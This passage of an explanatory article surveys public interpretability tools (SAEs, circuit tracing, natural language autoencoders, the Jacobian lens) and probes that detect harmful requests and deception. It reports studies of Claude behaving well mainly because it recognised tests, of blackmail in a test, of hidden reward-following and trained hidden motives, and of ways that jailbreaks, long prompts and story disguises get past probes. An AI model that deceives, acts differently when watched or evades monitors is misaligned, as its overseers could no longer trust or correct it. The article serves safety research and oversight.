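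The raw activations barely changed, with similarities of 0.96 or more throughout, but the SAE features changed much more. After training on 2,000 logical reasoning examples, their similarity was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22. Chopra concluded that fine-tuning rewrites parts of the model in ways that comparing raw activations doesn't reveal, and found that it also disturbs features with no obvious connection to the task.

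Part of this difference comes from the thresholds that SAE features have. In the earlier example, suppose the second feature's threshold is 0.9 and the activation moves from (4, 1) to (4, 0.8). The two activations have a similarity of 0.999, but the second feature switches off, so the similarity between the feature strengths is only 0.970. With thousands of features near their thresholds, small changes can make the overall difference look large. The SAE comparison is good for locating changes, but the drop to 0.557 doesn't mean that nearly half of the model's behaviour changed.

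Other researchers have used the releases to study SAEs themselves. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested 44 published SAEs from DeepMind, OpenAI and the Llama Scope project, along with six from Qwen-Scope. It measured the share of variation in the activations that each SAE failed to reproduce, where 0% is perfect and 100% is no better than always guessing the average. Two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B missed about 23% and 19%. A few huge activation values can make an SAE look more accurate than it is, but allowing for them raised these two figures by only about one percentage point each.

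*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method, BeFOND, with Gemma Scope. An ordinary sparse autoencoder calculates all its feature strengths in one pass, whereas BeFOND adjusts them repeatedly, so that when one feature explains part of an activation, similar features become weaker.

On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND needed about 6 million tokens of training text to match Gemma Scope SAEs at detecting concepts from a few features. DeepMind trained those SAEs on 8 billion tokens. BeFOND probably reduces computation by a smaller factor than it reduces training text, because it does more computation on each activation. If the method also works well on larger models, more groups could afford to train their own tools and would depend less on releases from big labs.

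### DeepMind's doubts about sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, nine months before Gemma Scope 2 came out, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported disappointing results with SAEs. They tested whether SAEs could do something useful that simpler methods could not, using the task of detecting prompts from users with harmful aims, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks.

The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, using activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some probes used a few SAE features, while an ordinary linear probe used a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation. The researchers expected the SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental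 patterns.

The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, meaning it had about a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single SAE feature could properly separate even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

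The team also gave a linear probe the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, this lowered the score by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAEs had evidently discarded information that the probe needed, like the small SAE in the earlier example, which discarded the 1 in (4, 1).

SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. While comparing features, they noticed that one for question marks separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could therefore have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team corrected this and other accidental differences before the final test, so the SAEs contributed to the linear probe's success.

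*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could also detect accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well as SAEs. This supports DeepMind's results, but the two studies aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

A later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the true features. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses, although artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that matter.

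On 1 December 2025, DeepMind's team announced a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had hoped to work out in detail how neural networks compute their answers. It would now concentrate on specific safety problems, try the simplest methods first, and judge progress by results on measurable tasks. Nanda presented the same change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

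The team thought it had wasted time in 2024 by judging SAEs mainly on how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error would help. The team concluded that SAEs are good at revealing things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it knows facts about a person, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for should collect examples of it and use a simpler method.

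Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the team's main examples. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers weakened this awareness by steering, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

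In the replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. Another, who had been sceptical of this kind of interpretability for years, thanked Nanda for changing course openly, since "most people pivot quietly". The team agreed that some researchers should continue with the more ambitious approach.

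### Releasing a tool while moving away from it

DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 less than three weeks after announcing this change. Much of the work must already have been done, because the technical paper is dated 16 September 2025. But the team had reported its negative results six months earlier, so it knew about them when it finished the project.

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that the team had given lower priority to basic research on SAEs but still hoped the tools would be useful to others. These positions are compatible because a lab deciding whether to train a new suite must weigh the benefits against the enormous cost, while someone who can download a finished suite only has to decide whether it is worth a few hours' work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly recommends that researchers who already have trained cross-layer transcoders use them as a standard tool.

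DeepMind also used the March experiments to improve the release. They had shown that further training on conversations made SAEs better at a chat-related task, and DeepMind used this approach for the chat versions in Gemma Scope 2. The report on those experiments also described a way to remove features that are active on a large share of tokens and are often hard to interpret. McDougall and colleagues used a stronger version that eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

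McDougall and colleagues also published a list of questions they hoped outsiders would answer. Several concern possible weaknesses of SAEs, including how they compare with simple methods on practical tasks. They were keen to see SAEs used to explain strange behaviour in models, but less interested in new SAE designs. Because the tools are public, others can check both the team's earlier enthusiasm and its later pessimism.

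A free suite could still do some harm by influencing what people choose to study. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had already invested too much in SAEs, and researchers with small budgets tend to choose projects for which good tools exist. DeepMind's official announcement called the tools "cutting-edge" and didn't mention the team's doubts, which appeared only in the technical paper and the researchers' own posts.

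DeepMind probably released both versions of Gemma Scope because tools for open models carry little commercial risk. A loss of interest in the tools would not explain the first release, which came in 2024, when SAEs were one of the team's main interests.

The team's new work may be harder to share because some of it uses material from Gemini, which Google keeps closed. For example, the team searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning for strange behaviour and signs that the model had detected it was being tested. The researchers acknowledge that access to the most advanced models and their training data gives them an advantage over outsiders. As they focus more on Gemini's behaviour, a larger share of their work will depend on a closed model.

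## Methods developed on closed models and released for open ones

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so it can't share interpretability tools the way Google DeepMind and Alibaba do. Instead, its researchers develop a method on Claude, publish their findings, and then release code and trained tools for open models made by Google, Meta or Alibaba. Outsiders get a working version of the method but can't use it to check the findings on Claude itself.

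Anthropic has done this with three methods. In each case it kept the tools for Claude.

| Method | Release | Findings mainly about | Public tools work on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | May 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and, later, Qwen3 |
| Natural language autoencoders | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Several models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B |
| Jacobian lens | July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Several models, including Qwen2.5 7B |

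### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing produces attribution graphs. Researchers first replace each MLP in the model with a transcoder. They then run a prompt, note which features are active, and calculate how much each one directly raises or lowers later features. If a feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to the later feature's score.

The calculation is simple because the method holds fixed how much the model draws on each earlier token and how it rescales activations between layers. Researchers then remove the least influential features, group similar ones and label the groups.

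Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a code library for making these graphs and a website where people can enter a prompt and explore the resulting graph. Users can also change a feature's strength and see how the output changes. The graphs for Gemma 2 2B use transcoders from DeepMind's Gemma Scope, which saved Anthropic some of the training. Anthropic notes that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

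One of the Claude findings was about poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku had a "rabbit" feature active before it began the next line. When Anthropic's researchers changed this feature, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the public library to look for similar planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They required evidence that a model's internal representation of a future word caused the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit it (backward planning).

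Their simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that has already selected "accountant" should write "an". All five models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but only the 14B model did so for "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the models worse at "an" cases. Multiplying the features by five in cases the models had got wrong sharply improved performance on "an", even in the 4B and 8B models.

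Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines, and the 14B model completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme. Strengthening the features for a different rhyme made the larger models switch to it about 40% of the time, so there was some planning. But the words before the rhyme didn't suit the new ending any better than the original words did. The models seemed to write most of the line first and look back for the rhyme only near the end.

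Other work with public transcoders has questioned how much they add. An MLP already has individual neurons, but researchers had mostly given up on interpreting them because each one responds to many unrelated things. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons they imitate, looking for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron.

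These near-copies were a minority of a transcoder's features, but they were active so often that they accounted for about half of all feature activity in later layers. In the Gemma models, the share rose from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 83% at 27 billion. They were also the only features that reliably reappeared when someone retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then used neurons in place of transcoders, keeping only the most active ones and training a small correction. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. Transcoders represented specific two-word phrases much better. The passage that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right phrase 76% of the time, while the passage for the chosen neuron almost never did.

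If these results hold up, outsiders depend less on labs for trained transcoders than they seemed to in 2025, because anyone who downloads an open model also gets its neurons. Only Anthropic can check whether its transcoders for Claude overlap with Claude's neurons to the same extent.

### Natural language autoencoders

An attribution graph takes skill to interpret, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

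The method uses three copies of the model. The first stays unchanged and supplies an activation, h. The second, the verbalizer, receives h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description, z. The third, the reconstructor, reads z and estimates h. It has only the layers up to the one that h came from. Training tries to minimize the squared error:

Loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The team reports accuracy as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

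FVE = 1 − Loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The team trained the reconstructor with ordinary regression and the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because a plain copy of Claude has never received an activation as input. The team therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize short texts as if describing what a language model would be thinking about, and trained both parts on those summaries. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

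Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used NLAs to look for signs that Claude recognized a test without mentioning it. The paper reports such signs in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding, 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

To get these figures, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. A grading model then counted the transcript if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The percentages therefore depend on the number of tokens sampled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only to compare situations, since 20% on this measure doesn't mean that Claude believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

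Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believed it was being tested, so the team checked the NLA measure by changing things that should affect that belief. They compared tests with real use, strengthened or weakened Claude's internal representation of being tested, and rewrote test questions to sound more realistic. The measure generally moved in the expected direction, although several of the differences from rewriting were small enough to be noise. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the measure showed less awareness of being tested than Claude's written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens missed the short passage where Claude said it suspected a test.

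In another experiment, AI agents tried to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, and agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

Two details make this result less impressive. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had already found a relevant feature in this same model, and NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention the underlying motive. In a real investigation, nobody would know the best layer in advance. The team had also adjusted an earlier grading scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which is the kind an NLA provides. They reasonably thought the old scheme undervalued such evidence, but the comparison depends partly on that judgment.

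Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for several open models. It kept the Claude versions, whose verbalizers are fine-tuned copies of Claude itself.

Training a new NLA takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a service that lets researchers use Anthropic's NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B instead of training their own. Users can make 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, which is enough to apply the 50-token measure to about 30 transcripts.

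Anthropic says the most important limitation is that NLA descriptions can be wrong. One description of the carrot poem quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Readers can catch that kind of mistake by checking the original, but they can't easily check a statement about the model's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighboring tokens and try to confirm them with another method.

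Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list further limitations. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Some information in an activation may be impossible to put into words. An NLA also produces about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Outside tests of NLAs

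Outsiders have used the public NLAs to test the method's central assumption, that a description is good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B and replaced one specific claim at a time in its descriptions with a false one. If the reconstructor was relying on that claim, the reconstruction should have become less accurate.

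This happened for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. Yet the descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Paraphrasing a description barely lowered its score, but hiding the main content words lowered it drastically. Dingeto concluded that the reconstructor relies on the gist of a description and makes little use of the specifics. The true share of claims that matter is probably above 2%, because the test isn't very sensitive.

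Anthropic had also found that themes were more reliable than details. Dingeto's result goes further, because it means a high reconstruction score is little reason to believe any particular detail. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a similar argument on philosophical grounds. They argue that a description can identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does, much as a nickname can pick out the right person without describing them accurately.

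A Danish group, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), got more encouraging results in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, which tested NLAs on four models from three families. One experiment used models trained to conceal a secret word. The researchers gave the NLA the difference between each altered model's activations and the original model's, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of the altered models. This test is fairly demanding because the researchers knew the word and could tell a correct description from one that only sounded plausible.

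*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, by an Anthropic Fellow and an Anthropic employee, tested NLAs on a question closer to a real investigation. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. When it answered incorrectly, they removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. A judge tried to predict the result from the NLA's description. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and several changes to the method didn't help.

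On two other tests, involving mathematical reasoning and the historical period of a text, longer training made the NLAs worse even though reconstruction kept improving. A lab that trains an NLA until reconstruction stops improving could therefore end up with a less useful tool. However, a short final training stage that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate.

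### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is much cheaper than an NLA. It lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate it from the model's Jacobian, a table showing how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For each layer, they take an average:

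J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation at that layer, and h_final is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts, which removes effects peculiar to a single text. To interpret an activation, researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's own final step, which uses a table, W, to give every word in the vocabulary a score:

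word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Multiplying W by J gives one direction for each word. Suppose the activation is (2, 1), the direction for "spider" is (3, 0), and the direction for "ant" is (1, 1). Without the rescaling, "spider" scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 and "ant" scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so "spider" ranks first.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which Claude completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens listed "spider", although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

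The researchers also applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail test. The lens's output included "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 normally never attempted blackmail in this test, but sometimes did when the researchers suppressed these and related words. As in Anthropic's steering experiments on the same model, its good behavior seemed to depend partly on recognizing the test.

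Anthropic released code for the lens and an online demonstration for open models. A public collection called *Jacobian Lens* offers ready-made lenses under a licence that allows almost any use.

Gurnee and colleagues list several weaknesses of the lens. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate to one another, and some lists make no sense. The team thinks the lens could help monitor models for bad intentions but doesn't claim it would be sufficient, because a harmful habit that training has made automatic might not show up.

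Anthropic gave Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's language model interpretability team, an early draft and invited him to review it publicly. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda (2026) describes repeating several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They used 25 prompts instead of 1,000 because the original paper showed that 10 worked almost as well. A rough lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour to make on eight processors.

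Nanda found the evidence from multi-step questions convincing but was less sure about the blackmail experiment. Suppressing the word "fake" may simply stop the model from writing it, which could change what the model does next regardless of what it had recognized. Nanda considers the lens about as useful as SAEs, and better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

A reader who replied to the review had tested the public lens for Qwen2.5 7B against success criteria set in advance. The task was to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, where 0.5 is chance, and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the reader had required. But on control examples with nothing to detect, the lens stayed close to chance, so it did not produce the false alarms that Nanda had expected.

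### OpenAI's releases

OpenAI followed the same pattern in 2024, when it released SAEs for GPT-2 small alongside its study of GPT-4. GPT-2 was five years old by then, so outside researchers could learn little from the public SAEs about the model people were using.

In late 2025 OpenAI took a different approach and trained small models in which most weights are zero. Each part of such a model has few connections, which makes its computations easier to follow. Neuronpedia hosts the results and one of the models, CircuitGPT-Python. Outsiders can repeat this work on the same model OpenAI studied, which isn't possible with GPT-4 or Claude. However, OpenAI built this model to be easy to interpret, and its simple circuits may not resemble those in a commercial model.

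### The Fellows programme and Neuronpedia

Much of Anthropic's public interpretability work comes through the Anthropic Fellows programme, in which researchers work on a project for a limited period with mentors from the company. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the circuit-tracing library as Fellows. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the NLA method as a Fellow, and Anthropic staff then helped apply it to Claude.

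Neuronpedia hosts interactive versions of all three methods, so people can try them without programming or owning expensive hardware. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site, and its funders include Anthropic. The site also accepts tools from outside contributors. Lin and Chanin invited researchers to send in NLAs for other models and to develop tests of the NLAs' reliability.

This arrangement makes some follow-up research easy to repeat. Hanna and Ameisen published their code and data, and say their experiments can run on a single processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. But the arrangement also makes it harder to distinguish inside work from outside work. Hanna did the planning study as a Fellow, and Ameisen works at Anthropic. The neuron comparison and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* also paired a Fellow with an employee.

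The last two papers show that people with ties to Anthropic have been willing to publish unflattering results, but these researchers share mentors, methods and probably some assumptions. The studies by Dingeto and the Danish group are better evidence of what researchers can do with the public material alone.

### What a replication on another model can confirm

Outsiders can't rerun the NLA experiments on Claude because they lack Claude's activations and an NLA that can interpret them. For the hidden-motive experiment, they would also need the altered version of Haiku 3.5. They do know a good deal about the procedure, because the SWE-bench Verified problems are public and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the grading model's instructions.

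Outside researchers could apply the same procedure to Gemma 3 27B. If Gemma showed more test awareness on SWE-bench problems than in ordinary conversations, that would be evidence that the measure works on more than one model. But it wouldn't show whether the figure for Claude should be 26%, 10% or 40%, because Gemma might recognize tests more or less often than Claude, and its NLA might be better or worse at detecting this.

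Using Claude through Anthropic's service doesn't solve the problem either. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number after hinting that even numbers would be rewarded. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team warns that the effect depends on small technical details and apparently doesn't occur through the public API, so paying customers can't reproduce the behavior, let alone check the NLA's explanation of it.

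When a replication on another model fails, the reason is often unclear. Anthropic could still be right about Claude 3.5 Haiku even though Qwen3 showed only weak planning in couplets, because the Qwen models may be too small or have had different training, or their transcoders may have missed the relevant features. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, which supports the explanation that the models were too small, but they had no transcoders for a similarly capable open model from another family. Nanda had a similar difficulty with the Jacobian lens. In Claude, replacing an intermediate step such as "France" changed the answer more effectively than replacing the answer itself, "Paris". On some Qwen prompts the two worked about equally well, which could reflect a real difference between the models or a weakness in the original interpretation.

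Successes on small models also don't always carry over to larger ones. NLA descriptions helped Qwen3-8B identify a writer's native language. But *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the texts, and it did much better than Qwen3-8B without any NLA. That left less hidden knowledge for an NLA to bring out, so the benefit measured on Qwen3-8B may be much smaller for the best commercial models.

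Replication is a better test of general claims than of particular figures. Hanna and Ameisen report that circuits for multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B look similar to those in Claude, and Nanda's group found that the Jacobian lens picks up intermediate steps in Qwen as well. A pattern that appears in two companies' models is less likely to be an accident of how one of them trained its model.

For findings specific to Claude, outsiders must rely mainly on Anthropic's own checks, some of which are quite strong. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples are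 evidence that doesn't depend on the NLA being right, but Anthropic hasn't released them or the early version of the model.

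## Probes and stored activations

A probe takes very little computation to train, unlike most of the tools described so far. Google and Anthropic have both built probes to protect their products. They have a reason to keep these probes secret that doesn't apply to most interpretability tools, because people who know how a probe works may find it easier to evade.

### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, such as harmful requests (y = 1) and harmless ones (y = 0). They run each text through the model and record an activation, a, at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all of them. The probe turns this activation into a probability:

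p = σ(w·a + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds a fixed number, b. The function σ converts this score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the following loss, which is small when p is close to the correct label:

Loss = average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

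Suppose each activation has two numbers, and training gives the probe weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = −3. A harmful request with the activation (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 3 = 2, so p, the probe's estimated probability that the request is harmful, is 0.88. A harmless request with the activation (1, 2) scores −3, so p is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe flags only the harmful request.

The best threshold for a probe depends partly on how rare harmful requests are. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests will raise about 10,000 false alarms per million requests and catch at most 100 harmful ones.

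Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold used in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of false statements at a 2% false alarm rate, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate.

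### Why a probe works on only one model

Like an SAE, a probe is tied to one layer of one model, because each weight applies to a particular position in the activation. If the harmful request has the activation (1, 3) at the next layer, the same probe gives it a probability of only 0.02.

A probe trained on one model may or may not work on a new version of it. Fine-tuning can leave activations mostly unchanged, which is why the SAEs for Dream-7B still worked on its instruction-following version. But even a small change can push a score below the threshold. If fine-tuning moves the harmful request from (3, 1) to (2.4, 1.4), p falls to 0.60 and the probe misses it. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained new detectors for every model, including each fine-tuned copy.

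Outside researchers who can't access a closed model's activations can partly compensate by running its text through an open model. *AgentDecept* ran transcripts of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and applied its probe to GLM's activations. This method can detect falsehoods recognizable from the text, but not anything that shows only in Gemini's own activations.

### Research probes for harmful requests

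People who publish probes for open models often also release their labelled text and code. Other researchers have used such material to show that many probes learn something other than what their makers intended.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) used public datasets to train probes to detect harmful requests in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. The accuracy of one probe for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.4% when it was tested on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, so it missed nearly all of them.

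The researchers then replaced the harmful parts of requests but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these harmless requests. Rewording the requests mostly solved the problem, which suggests that the probes had learned typical phrasings. The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

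Better training data can help, so DeepMind corrected accidental differences in the prompts for its Gemma 2 9B probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a similar problem. The first training examples that GPT-4o wrote relied too much on particular words, so the researchers changed the procedure. They also tested the probes on prompts written by people.

### Research probes for deception

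Deception is harder to label, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published a deception probe trained on factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate.

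Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could match this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, but the paper described using the average score of each answer, so someone with only the paper could not have found the discrepancy. Correcting the threshold lowered detection on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

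Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left alone, where 0.5 is chance. On models instructed to lie, the Apollo probe had a median score of 0.85, and a new probe that used the question "did you lie?" scored 0.81. On models trained to lie, their scores fell to 0.52 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues released their data, models and detectors, and *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) used transcripts from the institute to test its probes on unfamiliar examples.

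von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for simpler patterns that probes might mistake for honesty. One test asked a model for 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. Most of the earlier probes they tested scored below 0.2 on this kind of example, far worse than chance, because they treated obedience as a sign of truth. The lowest score, 0.032, belonged to the probe with the most training data, about 130,000 answers.

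The team fixed this by adding examples in which the model was instructed to give false answers. The new probe scored a perfect 1.0 on this test, which isn't surprising, since the team had designed its training data for this problem. More impressively, it scored 0.976 at separating true from false answers when the model was instructed to play characters such as a flat-earther. The researchers expect that other misleading patterns remain.

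In October 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, released a much larger training set of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the set and reports one experiment in which two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so the text did not show which model was lying. A large probe that used six layers detected 94% of the lies, with 3% false alarms.

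This result is much better than what Cooney and colleagues got with hidden goals, so the earlier failures may have been due to small probes and narrow training data. But most of the FIBS transcripts are artificial, and only 5.5% of them contain reasoning. Because the data is public, other researchers can check whether probes trained on it also fail to distinguish obedience from truth.

Results for one model may also not hold for another. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that deception probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were more than 90% accurate on some larger reasoning models. Even within one model, Llama 3.3 70B, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one kind of truth worked on several others but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear.

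### Google's probes for Gemini

A probe used in a product has to handle millions of ordinary requests as well as deliberate attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The published experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

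Long prompts were the main difficulty. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 10 consecutive tokens are part of an attack and score 5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt misses the attack. DeepMind's preferred probe takes weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest one, here 5. Taking the highest score can cause more false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One design that used the highest single-token scores wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

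The table compares DeepMind's preferred probe with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a separate classifier.

| Error | Averaging probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
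| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The preferred probe performed about as well overall as the full model and cost over 10,000 times less to run. Combining them worked best, reducing errors further, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. The combined system sent inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash when the probe's result was inconclusive, which happened about 8% of the time.

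DeepMind also published its rule for choosing a threshold. The rule minimizes a weighted average of the error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Under an earlier version that gave missed attacks a weight of 1, the preferred design missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%, but wrongly flagged only 0.2% of ordinary prompts.

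### Anthropic's probes for Claude
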